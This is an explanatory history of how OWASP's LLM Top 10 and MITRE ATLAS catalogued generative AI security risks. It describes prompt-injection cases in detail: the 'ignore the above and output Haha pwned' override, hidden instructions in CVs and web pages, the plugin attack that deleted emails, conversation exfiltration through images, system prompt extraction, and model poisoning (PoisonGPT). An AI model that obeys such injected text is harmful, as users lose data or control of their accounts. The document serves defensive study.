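# How Security Standards Bodies Took In Generative AI, 2023 to 2025

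## What these bodies produce, and where AI security stood in early 2023

People who defend computer systems work from shared reference documents, such as numbered records of known flaws, catalogues of attackers' methods, lists of the most serious risks, and formal standards. OWASP, MITRE and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), publish many of the best known. Between 2023 and 2025 all four extended their work to generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content rather than only classifying or predicting. Most of the effort concerned large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and then continue or answer whatever text they receive.

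All four are standards bodies in a broad sense, because others treat their documents as a shared reference. They differ in who funds them, who takes part and how binding their documents are.

### The four organisations

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, began in December 2001 and is now a US nonprofit foundation with an elected board. Volunteers write its documents, which it has no power to enforce. Anyone can take part in its projects and its more than 250 local chapters. OWASP accepts grants from companies and foundations, but it describes itself as strictly vendor neutral and endorses none of its supporters.

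MITRE is a not-for-profit company founded in 1958 to advise US government agencies on systems engineering. It runs six of the country's 42 federally funded research and development centres (MITRE, 2026), and NIST sponsors the one for cybersecurity, according to OpenSSF's *MITRE* (2025). Its security catalogues are therefore largely a government-funded public service, though outsiders supply much of the content by reporting flaws and attacks. The catalogues have authority because security tools and company reports use MITRE's names and numbers, which others in the field then have to know.

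NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, funded by Congress. For the 2026 fiscal year it requested about $707 million for its main research account (NIST, 2025). *Securing the DotGov*, congressional testimony by Romine, the head of NIST's information technology laboratory, stresses how much the agency relies on comments from industry, universities and other parts of government. One workshop on software security in June 2021 drew more than 1,400 participants and 150 position papers. NIST is not a regulator, and companies may ignore its guidance, but a law or presidential order can require federal agencies to follow it. NIST wrote the Cybersecurity Framework for private owners of critical infrastructure, for example, and a 2017 executive order directed federal agencies to use it (NIST, *Extended Fact Sheet*, 2022).

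ETSI, an association under French law, has more than 850 member organisations from over 60 countries. Most of its income comes from membership fees, which are higher for larger members. ETSI says that 15 to 20 per cent of its budget comes from the European Commission and the European Free Trade Association. Members propose the work, draft the documents and vote on them. ETSI is one of only three organisations that the European Union recognises as makers of European Standards.

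That recognition affects what counts as a "standard". StandICT.eu's *ICT Standardisation Landscape* describes formal standardisation as following well-defined procedures, open to all, that end in consensus among the interested parties. The World Trade Organization's definition, which ETSI's *Understanding standards* repeats, also requires approval by a recognised standardising body and adds that compliance is not mandatory. OWASP and MITRE are not formal standards organisations by either description, but industry still calls their documents standards. Radical Notion's *What is MITRE?*, an explainer on vulnerability management, describes MITRE's lists as "open standards". OWASP's best-known product, the Top 10, ranks the most critical risks to web applications. It has been called a standard since 2003, against the wishes of some who wrote it. One writer of the 2007 edition told Pivot Point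 Security (2020) about putting a notice at the front that the document was not a standard, which had no effect. OWASP itself calls the Top 10 both "the reference standard" and an "awareness document" on a single page.

### What each kind of document is for

| Kind of document | What it lets its user do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Choose which few risks to learn about and tackle first | OWASP Top 10 |
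| Attack catalogue | Look up how attackers operate and compare defences against each technique | MITRE ATT&CK |
| Weakness list | Name the type of mistake behind a flaw, whatever the product | Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), from MITRE |
| Vulnerability record | Check whether a specific product has a known flaw, and refer to that flaw by number | Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), from MITRE |
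| Taxonomy | Sort attacks or risks into named classes with definitions, so that two readers mean the same thing | NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning |
| Profile | Apply a general framework to one technology or industry | NIST's manufacturing profile of its Cybersecurity Framework |
| Formal standard | Build, buy or assess a product against agreed requirements | ETSI's Technical Specifications and European Standards |

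A single flaw can appear in several of these. Suppose the login form in a piece of online shop software lets a visitor run commands on the database behind it. That flaw gets a CVE number, which businesses using the software can look up to find out whether they need the fix. The underlying type of mistake has a CWE entry, which toolmakers can use to build scanners that look for it in other programs. The OWASP Top 10 covers the whole family of such flaws under "injection", so a developer who has read only that list still knows to watch for them.

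OWASP calls its Top 10 the "bare minimum" as a coding or testing standard, because the list describes risks, and many risks are hard to test for. The 2021 edition, for example, includes "insecure design", which no scanning tool can reliably detect. OWASP recommends its longer Application Security Verification Standard for checking an application requirement by requirement.

Formal standards differ in how they are approved and in their legal effect. An ETSI Technical Specification (TS) contains technical requirements that people need quickly, and the committee that drafted it also approves it. A European Standard (EN) goes to national standards organisations, which consult at home and then vote. According to ETSI's *Standards making process*, approval requires 71 per cent of the weighted votes cast. An EN that the European Commission has requested in support of a law can become a harmonised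 standard, which manufacturers can follow to show that a product satisfies the law. Nothing OWASP or MITRE publishes has that legal effect.

### How an LLM application reads text

An LLM predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from all the tokens so far. To build a translation service, a developer writes a fixed instruction ("Translate the following text from English to French"), appends the user's text, and sends the combined text to the model. Developers call the fixed part the system prompt when it sets an application's general behaviour. Many applications also fetch emails, documents or web pages relevant to the user's request and add them to the text, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives text from the developer, the user and whoever wrote the retrieved material as a single stream.

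In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed what this made possible using OpenAI's GPT-3. Goodside replaced the sentence in the translation prompt with an order to ignore the directions above and output "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did so. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's instruction that the text might contain tricks the model must not fall for, but GPT-3 still followed the inserted order. The programmer Willison (2022) reported the trials in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and proposed the name "prompt injection" for input that makes a model act against the instructions of the application's developer.

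The attacker can be someone other than the user. If a recruiter uses an LLM to score CVs, a candidate can hide an instruction in their CV to approve it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in material the model will read. It is more worrying than the direct form when the application can send email or run code, because a stranger's web page may then trigger actions in the user's account.

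Willison chose the name for its likeness to SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and a careless program builds its query by joining strings, just as the translation service builds its prompt. For example, it might insert the username a visitor typed into a command that looks up a user. If the visitor types a quotation mark, a semicolon and a command to delete the user table, the intended query ends early and the database also runs the visitor's command.

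Programmers know how to prevent this. With a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database treats that text as data, whatever characters it contains. Willison hoped for an equivalent in which the model would take instructions through one parameter and data through another. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted the two separately, and that injection through the data still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought such a separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with the LLM designs of the day.

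A database engine executes commands and stores values by different operations, while an LLM only predicts the next token. A label marking a passage as data is also text, and it may or may not affect the model's output. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces many security problems of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data, and notes the similarity to SQL injection. The two do share a cause, but in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C called the comparison dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix, and there may never be one.

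Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by screening input for attacks, marking untrusted passages, or training a model to favour the developer's text. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out, which is a weak position in security. Willison (2022) observed in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that if a defence works in 99 per cent of cases, somebody will find the remaining 1 per cent, and that it may fail on each new version of the model. David C therefore recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code outside the model. For example, an LLM that reads mail from strangers should have no access to privileged tools.

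Attacks other than prompt injection also matter here. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to break its own safety rules, and people disagree about whether it is a kind of prompt injection. Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from so that the model later misbehaves. Evasion is altering the input to a trained model so that it makes a mistake, as when small changes to a stop sign cause an image classifier to mistake it for a speed limit sign.

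### The record before ChatGPT

Researchers had been studying poisoning and evasion for years under the name adversarial machine learning, but they had little evidence of anyone doing either outside a laboratory. In July 2022, two policy centres, at Georgetown and Stanford universities, held a workshop for security practitioners, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and officials. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), came out in April 2023 and reviewed the public record as of September 2022.

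They knew of one CVE entry about a flaw in a machine-learning model. An attacker could extract a working copy of the spam-scoring model in an email filter from the security company Proofpoint, then use it to get messages past the filter. MITRE's collection of attacks on AI held 15 cases, only one of which resembled a real-world attack of a type that researchers study. That case was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016, users taught it to be offensive, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Even Tay is a doubtful example of an attack. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) places it in a grey area, since people may feed a system bad input out of curiosity or for fun.

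The true number of attacks was certainly higher. Vassilev and colleagues describe two more real poisoning campaigns from the same period as Tay or later, one against Gmail's spam filter and one against VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software. Musser and colleagues thought MITRE's collection was a severe undercount. Companies feared the publicity, many security teams lacked the skills to recognise an attack on a model, and there was no trusted forum for sharing reports of attacks. Workshop participants suspected that some firms preferred not to look. The small numbers are therefore good evidence that defenders had few cases to learn from, but not that attacks were rare.

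These flaws were also hard to treat like ordinary software bugs. A programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code, but a flaw in a model arises from the interaction of training data and training algorithm. Removing it may require expensive retraining, which could reduce performance and introduce new flaws. It can also be unclear what counts as a flaw, since someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may be attacking it or may just be shielding their eyes from the sun. The usual techniques for separating input from code, for which CWE has a whole class of entries, did not generally seem to work for models. Keeping a vulnerability secret until a patch is ready also makes less sense when there may never be a patch. One participant saw this as a reason for longer secrecy, while another saw it as a reason to warn users immediately.

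The workshop nonetheless advised against a separate system for AI. Most participants thought existing processes, including CVE, were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities if security staff and machine-learning engineers worked together to apply them. They were less hopeful about more standards. Musser and colleagues found the available guidance on AI security vague, even as NIST was completing its general framework for AI risk. They urged governments to provide test beds as well as write standards, because developers could not learn from a general document how to verify a particular model.

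Their workshop had met four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users were soon working together on jailbreaks. The report mentions this in an endnote, and says such attacks may look nothing like the sophisticated methods in the research literature. Much of that literature concerned images, and often assumed an attacker who could adjust individual pixels. The new attacks consisted of ordinary sentences, which anyone could write and share. A recruitment company had already faced such attacks in September 2022, when strangers got its GPT-3 Twitter bot to accuse a US senator of being the Zodiac Killer.

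At the start of 2023, the standards bodies had a large body of academic work on attacks that few people had seen in practice, and only a handful of incidents. Companies were suddenly building generative AI into products for the general public. The standards bodies had little data for ranking the risks and few cases to catalogue. Nobody had a fix that they could standardise for prompt injection, the flaw that most clearly set LLM applications apart from older software.

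## OWASP: a ranked list made by volunteers

OWASP's volunteers had few incidents to draw on, so they ranked the risks of LLM applications by judgement and vote. Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, which sells application security tools, started the project. In the spring of 2023 he looked for research on LLM security and found plenty about AI in general but very little organised work on language models.

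Wilson describes what happened next in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of an O'Reilly book for developers. Wilson collected the papers and blog posts that did exist and used ChatGPT to summarise them, then gave it a few entries from OWASP's Top 10 for web applications and asked for a draft list for LLMs in a similar format. Wilson sent the result to Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP, who had written the first Top 10 in 2001 and was Contrast's chief technology officer. Wilson wanted to know whether the list looked novel and worth pursuing, and Williams was encouraging, though Wilson had not told Williams that ChatGPT had written most of it.

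Little of that text seems to have survived. ReversingLabs, a software security company, published the ten entries of the project's first draft, which presumably stayed close to ChatGPT's version. Only four are recognisable in the finished list: prompt injection, data leakage, training data poisoning and overreliance on the model. Several of the others resemble entries in OWASP's older lists, unsurprisingly given the examples Wilson had supplied. Two of them, "unauthorized code execution" and "SSRF vulnerabilities" (in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests), describe what an attacker achieves, which can result from many different mistakes. The volunteers later treated both as possible results of a single mistake, failing to check a model's output.

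The OWASP Foundation approved the project in May 2023. Wilson had expected 10 or 15 people to be interested, but 260 soon joined the expert group, and they gave themselves eight weeks to finish a first version. In August, Wilson said in The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson and Gavin Klondike -- OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release* that if they had taken the usual year, the field would have changed before they published. Version 1.0 came out on 1 August. By then a core team of 15 was leading more than 100 active contributors.

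### How a proposal became an entry

Members spent a month brainstorming and wrote up 43 distinct threats, according to OWASP's (2023) introduction to version 1.1 of the list. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* puts the number of proposals at over 45. The contributors voted in several rounds until ten remained. A sub-team then refined each entry's description, examples, prevention advice and attack scenarios. The project also invited public comment, and further votes settled the order.

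The drafts show that people used the chance to comment. OWASP (2023) released version 0.5 on 1 July, with separate entries for Permission Issues and Insecure Plugins. In version 0.9, the release candidate, it merged the two into Insecure Plugin Design and gave the free place to Model Theft, which had narrowly missed the earlier draft. By this stage each sub-team had at least 12 experts. The US Department of Health and Human Services referred to version 0.5 in a July advisory on AI and cybersecurity in healthcare, before the list was final.

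Gavin Klondike, a security consultant, wrote the entry on Insecure Output Handling with a few others. It grew out of a threat model, a diagram of an application that marks where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust. Klondike saw that developers tended to put the LLM on the trusted side of the boundary, with the company's databases and internal functions, and the user on the other. But users can largely control what the LLM produces through their prompts. LangChain, a library for building LLM applications, had passed a model's output straight to a program that runs Python code, so an attacker could run commands on the server by asking the model for them. Klondike recommended treating the LLM as another user and checking everything it sends.

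In both drafts the volunteers defined Insecure Output Handling as a type of prompt injection. By version 1.1 they had separated the two and defined it as any failure to check a model's output before another component uses it. The later definition is better because an application that runs unchecked output is also at risk from the model's mistakes, even without an attacker.

### What the ranking measured

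The team considered how sophisticated each vulnerability was and how relevant it was to the way people use LLMs, according to Infosecurity Magazine. John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core group, told the magazine that prompt injection came first because developers face it whatever model they use and however they use it. He said Insecure Plugin Design came seventh because it affects only applications with plugins, the add-ons that let a model look things up or take actions. Wilson, however, said on The Application Security Podcast that prompt injection came first because it was the easiest flaw to exploit at the time. The voters may not all have used the same criteria.

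Neither explanation involves counting attacks or adding up their costs. OWASP had data from more than 40 partner organisations for its 2021 list of web application risks. The LLM project had no comparable data, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that later editions would probably use more data from real breaches. Seventh place is therefore not evidence that plugins are fairly safe, and they may be one of the largest risks for a company whose application relies on them.

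Real attacks also tend to involve several entries at once. Klondike described one against a ChatGPT plugin from Zapier, a company that connects online services. A user asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to delete all the user's emails. ChatGPT passes the instruction to the plugin, which already has access to the mailbox and carries it out. This attack combines prompt injection with poor plugin design and what OWASP calls Excessive Agency, where an application gives the model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. Zapier responded by requiring the user to confirm each action. This did not prevent prompt injection, the top entry on the list, but the plugin could no longer delete emails without the user's consent.

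The votes could also hide disagreement. Excessive Agency finished eighth, but Wilson recalled that some contributors thought it was the biggest security problem on the list, while others thought it was not a security problem at all.

### A second edition, and sponsors

Wilson initially planned to publish a second version in the first half of 2024. In April of that year OWASP (2024) set out a timetable that put publication on 1 October. Contributors would vote on the existing entries in late April, propose new ones until mid-June and vote on those by the end of the month. They would spend July counting votes, merging similar proposals and shortening the list. August was for data analysis and a vote on the ranking, and September for editing and layout.

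The call for entries produced 34 candidates. In its June 2024 newsletter, OWASP urged readers to "Vote Early & Vote Often" and asked, perhaps as a joke, whether the list should become a Top 20 or a Top 40. According to OWASP's July 2024 newsletter, the project put the raw voting results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where anyone could inspect them. The work then overran, and in October Sankar (2024), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications Newsletter*, was still asking readers to vote for their favourite candidates. The new edition appeared on 18 November 2024, with 2025 in its title.

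In that edition's opening letter (OWASP, 2024), the project leads credit brainstorming sessions, votes and feedback from professionals. They refer to real exploits and recent incidents but give no counts. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, Wilson said Sensitive Information Disclosure rose from sixth to second because developers kept assuming that LLMs would protect private data, and the models repeatedly failed to. Supply chain risks, which come from models, data and software that a developer obtains from others, rose from fifth to third. Wilson said these risks had been mostly theoretical in 2023, but people had since found poisoned models and tainted datasets in use. Klondike had predicted in August 2023 that this entry would climb to second or third. Wilson's points are reasonable grounds for moving an entry up, but they don't show that supply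 chain attacks did more harm than, say, unchecked output, which fell from second to fifth.

OWASP (2024) also announced a sponsorship programme with Gold, Silver and Corporate levels in its 19 November press release for the new edition. The first 11 sponsors included Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, Lakera, HiddenLayer, Lasso Security, Prompt Security and PromptArmor. OWASP explained that the foundation could give the project only limited resources, and told potential sponsors that they would enhance their reputation as thought leaders and learn about industry trends.

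Several of these companies, including HiddenLayer and Lakera, specialised in protecting AI systems, so they stood to gain if the list drew attention to risks that their products address. Lasso Security said it sponsored the list and contributed to it, and PromptArmor said it supplied intelligence on AI threats. One of the five references in the 2025 entry on system prompts is to material from Prompt Security. None of this is evidence that a company paid for an entry, and the programme opened only after the list was complete. Security companies had taken part as volunteers from the beginning, and Wilson worked for one.

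### The two lists side by side

| Rank | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | Origin of the 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Same place |
| 2 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Up from 6 |
| 3 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Up from 5 |
| 4 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Down from 3, with a wider title |
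| 5 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Down from 2, with a new title |
| 6 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Up from 8 |
| 7 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | New |
| 8 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | New |
| 9 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Same place, with a new title |
| 10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Down from 4, formerly Model Denial of Service |

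Denial of service means overloading a system so that it becomes slow or unavailable to others. The volunteers widened the denial-of-service entry into Unbounded Consumption because heavy use of an LLM can also leave its owner with an enormous bill. Model Theft no longer had its own entry, but Unbounded Consumption includes attempts to copy a model by sending it large numbers of queries. Embeddings, also called vectors, are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Applications that use retrieval-augmented generation search a database of embeddings to find relevant passages. Wilson considered the entry on embeddings the biggest development in the new edition, since most companies' LLM applications now used retrieval-augmented generation.

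Insecure Plugin Design was on the list only briefly. OpenAI released its official ChatGPT plugin system while the volunteers were writing the 2023 list. Wilson recalled that the first draft didn't include plugins, and that the volunteers added them soon afterwards because people were already exploiting them. Besides the Zapier case, one plugin let attackers make a user's private code repositories public. The 2023 entry is mainly advice for plugin developers, who should accept specific, typed parameters and reject free text where possible. They should also not assume that a request came from the user, since another plugin or a malicious web page may have produced it.

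The 2025 edition drops this entry and covers its subject under more general headings. The project leads wrote that Excessive Agency had become more important now that LLMs act as agents or use plugins. Under Improper Output Handling, they kept a 2023 scenario about a chatbot that accidentally shuts down its own plugin, but replaced "plugin" with "extension". The broader wording will probably stay relevant longer than an entry tied to one kind of product, but a developer writing an extension no longer has a single entry to consult.

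Overreliance concerned people and systems that trust an LLM too much. Wilson's examples included lawyers who filed a brief full of court cases that GPT-4 had invented. Programmers face a similar danger when a model recommends a software package that does not exist, because attackers have learned which names models tend to invent and have published malicious packages under them. In 2025 the volunteers renamed the entry Misinformation, which shifts attention from the user's trust to the model's false statement. The new edition still uses the old name in its section on Improper Output Handling, where OWASP explains how that flaw differs from "Overreliance".

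System Prompt Leakage moved in the opposite direction, from an example to an entry. In 2023 it was one attack scenario under Prompt Injection, in which an attacker asks a model to ignore its instructions and repeat its system prompt. Contributors then asked for a full entry, and the project leads agreed because many developers had wrongly assumed that nobody could extract these prompts. But OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that a system prompt is not a secret and that its disclosure "does not present the real risk". The mistakes are putting passwords in the prompt or relying on it to enforce permissions. Suppose a bank tells its chatbot in the system prompt that customers may transfer at most $5,000 a day. An attacker gains little by reading the limit if ordinary code enforces it, but if only the prompt does, an attacker may persuade the model to ignore the limit even if the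 prompt never leaks. A reader who sees only the entry's title could conclude that the solution is to hide the prompt better. For the 2026 edition OWASP renamed the entry "hidden context exposure", according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

### Harang's critique

Rich Harang, who works in LLM security, had contributed to the previous version of the list but not to this one. Harang reviewed the new edition entry by entry in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* on 8 January 2025, and approved of the entries on prompt injection and improper output handling. Harang also liked the advice on Excessive Agency, but would have called that entry "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", after the old security principle that a program should have only the access it needs. Most of Harang's complaints were about the other entries, where the recommended defences often did not match the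 threats.

One example was homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. It can protect a user's question from whoever operates the computer running the model. Harang objected that it does nothing to stop someone who can send prompts and read the answers from getting sensitive data out of the model. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* does recommend it, to keep data confidential while the model processes it. But in the attack scenarios that follow, a user receives somebody else's personal data, an attacker gets past the input filters, and a company carelessly includes sensitive data in training. Harang is right that homomorphic encryption is the wrong tool, because the danger each time is that the model will reveal information in its answers, which have to be readable for the application to be of any use.

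Harang made a similar objection to federated learning, in which many devices help to train a model while each keeps its own data. The technique reduces the need to collect data in one place, and OWASP claims little more for it in the entry on sensitive information. Harang's objection is only partly fair there, since an application's owner may well want to avoid holding the data. It is much stronger against OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, where the volunteers recommend testing a model with "adversarial techniques, such as federated learning". Federated learning is a way to train a model and cannot test its resistance to attack. It may even make poisoning easier, since nobody can inspect all the data. The volunteers had already described it as a technique for adversarial robustness in version 1.1, and they did not correct the error in at least one full revision.

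Harang considered the poisoning entry's failure to recommend access control on training data a more serious fault. Cleaning a dataset achieves little if an attacker can contaminate it again, so the first defence against poisoning should be to restrict who can change the data. None of the entry's ten recommendations does this. OWASP advises developers to keep a record of every version of a dataset, which may reveal tampering afterwards. It also recommends controls on which sources the model can draw from, but these do not stop an intruder or a disgruntled employee from altering an approved source. Elsewhere in the list, OWASP recommends restricting access to sensitive data, but the purpose is to stop people from reading it. Harang's criticism is correct, and access control is one of the most basic measures in computer security.

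Harang also found the categories muddled. Supply Chain covers software, models, data and legal risks, and overlaps heavily with Data and Model Poisoning. It also includes an attack that recovers other people's data from a graphics processor's memory, which Harang would have put under Sensitive Information Disclosure. Unbounded Consumption begins with overload and cost, then turns to copying a model, with defences that have little to do with limiting use. Harang thought that Vector and Embedding Weaknesses could be split among three other entries, and that poisoning and indirect prompt injection were partly mixed up in it. Harang would call it poisoning when an attacker adds false material for the model to repeat, and prompt injection when the attacker tries to control precisely what the model produces, but admitted that this distinction was debatable.

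These overlaps matter less than a missing defence, because a developer who reads the whole document will still find most of the advice. But they make the list harder to use as OWASP intends, to decide which risks to tackle first, because the third and fourth entries share so much content that their ranks are difficult to compare.

The volunteers' process may explain some of these faults. Voters could favour a proposed risk because it was important, without checking every defence listed under it. Sub-teams had worked separately on the 2023 entries, so each could write a sensible entry that overlapped with another team's. Harang did not see the 2025 discussions and made no claim about what caused the faults.

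Harang did not want OWASP to withdraw the list. The post opens with the view that "something is better than nothing" and ends by calling the list a net good because it makes people aware of LLM security risks they may not know about. This is a convincing defence of the list as a way to raise awareness. In early 2023 a developer had only scattered papers and blog posts to go on, but by the end of 2024 could learn from a single document that prompt injection has no complete fix and that a model needs tightly limited permissions. The defence is weaker for the list's recommendations. A team that spends its budget on homomorphic encryption to stop a chatbot from revealing customer records may be worse off than one that had no advice and asked a specialist.

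### From one list to a project

By November 2024 the group behind the list had more than 5,500 members and the support of over 110 companies. It had already produced a checklist on AI security and governance, and it became the GenAI Security Project as its work spread beyond the Top 10. In March 2025 OWASP gave flagship status to both the project and the AI Exchange, a separate OWASP effort on AI security. The project had passed 30,000 members by September 2026, when OWASP (2026) announced the next edition of the LLM list and a new standard for controlling AI agents.

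The 2023 list covered agents, which use an LLM to choose and carry out a series of actions, mainly under Excessive Agency, an entry that some contributors had not wanted at all. The volunteers expanded that entry for the 2025 edition because developers were giving models more autonomy and less human oversight. In December 2025, according to Real Python, OWASP released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It has continued to update the LLM list too.

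## MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of attacks built from reported cases

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. It includes an attack only if somebody has shown that it works, either in a real attack or in a demonstration, whereas OWASP's list could include a risk if enough volunteers voted for it. ATLAS is the collection in which Musser and colleagues found only 15 cases in 2022.

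### A copy of ATT&CK, with two additions

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released with help from 11 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Microsoft had surveyed 28 organisations about the security of their machine-learning systems, and 25 said they lacked the right tools. According to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), security analysts in particular tended to see such attacks as a future problem. Microsoft and MITRE presented the attacks in a format that analysts already used every day.

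ATLAS takes that format from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders operate in ordinary computer networks. ATT&CK is a large table. Each column is a tactic, a goal the attacker has at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. The column lists techniques for achieving that goal, some of which have narrower sub-techniques. One ATLAS technique is to search public technical material for clues about a company's models, with sub-techniques for searching journals, preprint repositories and technical blogs.

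In the July 2026 version, 14 of the 16 tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two cover steps that ordinary intruders don't need. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach the model, such as knowing its internals, sending it queries through a product, or standing in front of the camera that supplies its data. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the target model to practise on. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it hard to prevent.

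MITRE had a practical reason to keep so many of ATT&CK's columns. Microsoft had found that attackers combined familiar methods, such as phishing and moving from one machine to another, with attacks on the model itself. It had also found that thieves usually copied a model to help them get past the original, as in the Proofpoint case. An analyst who knew only the machine-learning part of such an attack would miss much of it.

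ATLAS also contains case studies and mitigations. For each case study, MITRE records who attacked what and when, and breaks the attack into steps that correspond to techniques. A mitigation is a defensive measure that may stop one or more techniques. MITRE (2023) had released a draft set of mitigations by November 2023.

The catalogue got its present name in spring 2021, when more companies joined and MITRE wanted something catchier to encourage adoption, according to Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*. The catalogue had only 30 techniques and 13 case studies when MITRE (2021) opened the ATLAS website that June.

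### What counts as evidence

MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, the project's first public page, set three conditions for case studies. The attack had to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system, the target had to be a commercial system in use, and the contributor needed permission to publish. The second condition would have excluded most academic research, but MITRE did not always enforce it. In the case study numbered first in ATLAS, researchers at Palo Alto Networks attacked a model they had built to resemble the one in their company's product.

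By 2023 MITRE had settled on a looser description of ATLAS, under which it would draw on attacks observed in the real world and on "realistic demonstrations" by security groups and red teams (people who attack a system to test it). Researchers could therefore contribute an attack before any criminal had used it.

The evidence for individual techniques still varied a great deal, and for years readers had no quick way to see the difference. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records that the catalogue began grading the evidence for each technique in September 2025. "Realized" means an attacker has used the technique in a real incident. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or against a realistic system. "Feasible" means it has worked only in a research or academic setting, which is weaker evidence than MITRE's usual description of ATLAS suggests. The grades are an improvement because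 a bank with limited time can now start with the techniques attackers have already used.

### The generative AI update of November 2023

On 6 November 2023, MITRE and Microsoft announced their first big generative AI update to ATLAS. MITRE (2023) cited three cases from that year among the reasons for the new tactics and techniques.

The first was the ChatGPT plugin privacy leak. In May 2023 the security blog Embrace the Red showed that a web page could take over a ChatGPT conversation if the user had a plugin that read web pages. Instructions on the page made ChatGPT include an image from the attacker's server in its reply. ChatGPT loaded the image automatically, and the request for it sent the user's conversation to the attacker. The researcher also got the web-reading plugin, WebPilot, to trigger a plugin from the travel company Expedia without the user asking for it.

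The plugin leak is fairly easy to trace into the catalogue, although MITRE's announcement does not match each case with the techniques that came from it. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, lists the step involving Expedia under Privilege Escalation, the tactic of gaining extra permissions. MITRE had borrowed that tactic from ATT&CK in October 2023, just before the announcement. "LLM Plugin Compromise" is the technique that fits the step. In it, an attacker uses a model's access to plugins to do things the attacker could not do directly. A blog post about two plugins had become a general entry that a defender could apply to any application with plugins.

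In PoisonGPT, researchers at Mithril Security altered an open-source LLM so that it gave a false answer to a factual question, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models. The model would have seemed normal to anyone who downloaded it. This case is less clearly linked to a new technique, because ATLAS already had a poisoning case, in which someone flooded VirusTotal with altered samples of malicious software, and a supply chain case, in which someone published a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. PoisonGPT mainly showed that both problems applied to LLMs, and that an attacker could tamper with a finished model without touching its training data.

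The third case, MathGPT, was a public website that answered maths questions by having GPT-3 write Python code and then running it. A user, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp, found prompts that made GPT-3 write other code, which revealed the site's secret key for GPT-3 and could make the site unavailable. OWASP's volunteers called this flaw Insecure Output Handling.

MITRE called these three cases "incidents" in its announcement but labelled them "exercise" in ATLAS, because the people responsible were demonstrating a weakness. The cases therefore gave the new entries on generative AI good evidence that the attacks worked, but no evidence that criminals were using them.

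### Companies begin to supply the cases

MITRE needed more cases than its own staff could find. On 11 June 2024 its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which runs research projects with companies, started one called Secure AI. Sundar (2024) explained in *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems* that the companies would contribute expertise and money. The project aimed to share information about incidents, write new case studies, describe mitigations, and keep ATLAS in line with the current version of ATT&CK.

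Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024) reported the first results that September in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*. The 15 participants included Microsoft, Intel, CrowdStrike and several banks. They had set up a website where trusted contributors could exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents, the kind of forum Musser and colleagues had found missing. They had also added case studies, including one on the hijacking of servers running Ray, a tool for large AI workloads.

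One of the new cases shows how MITRE turns a report into techniques. It concerned the danger, also described in OWASP's entry on Overreliance, that attackers will publish malicious software packages under names ChatGPT has invented. MITRE divided this into two techniques, "Discover LLM Hallucinations" and "Publish Hallucinated Entities". The division helps defenders because the steps happen in different places. A company can hardly stop a stranger from asking a chatbot for package names, but it can check packages before its programmers install them.

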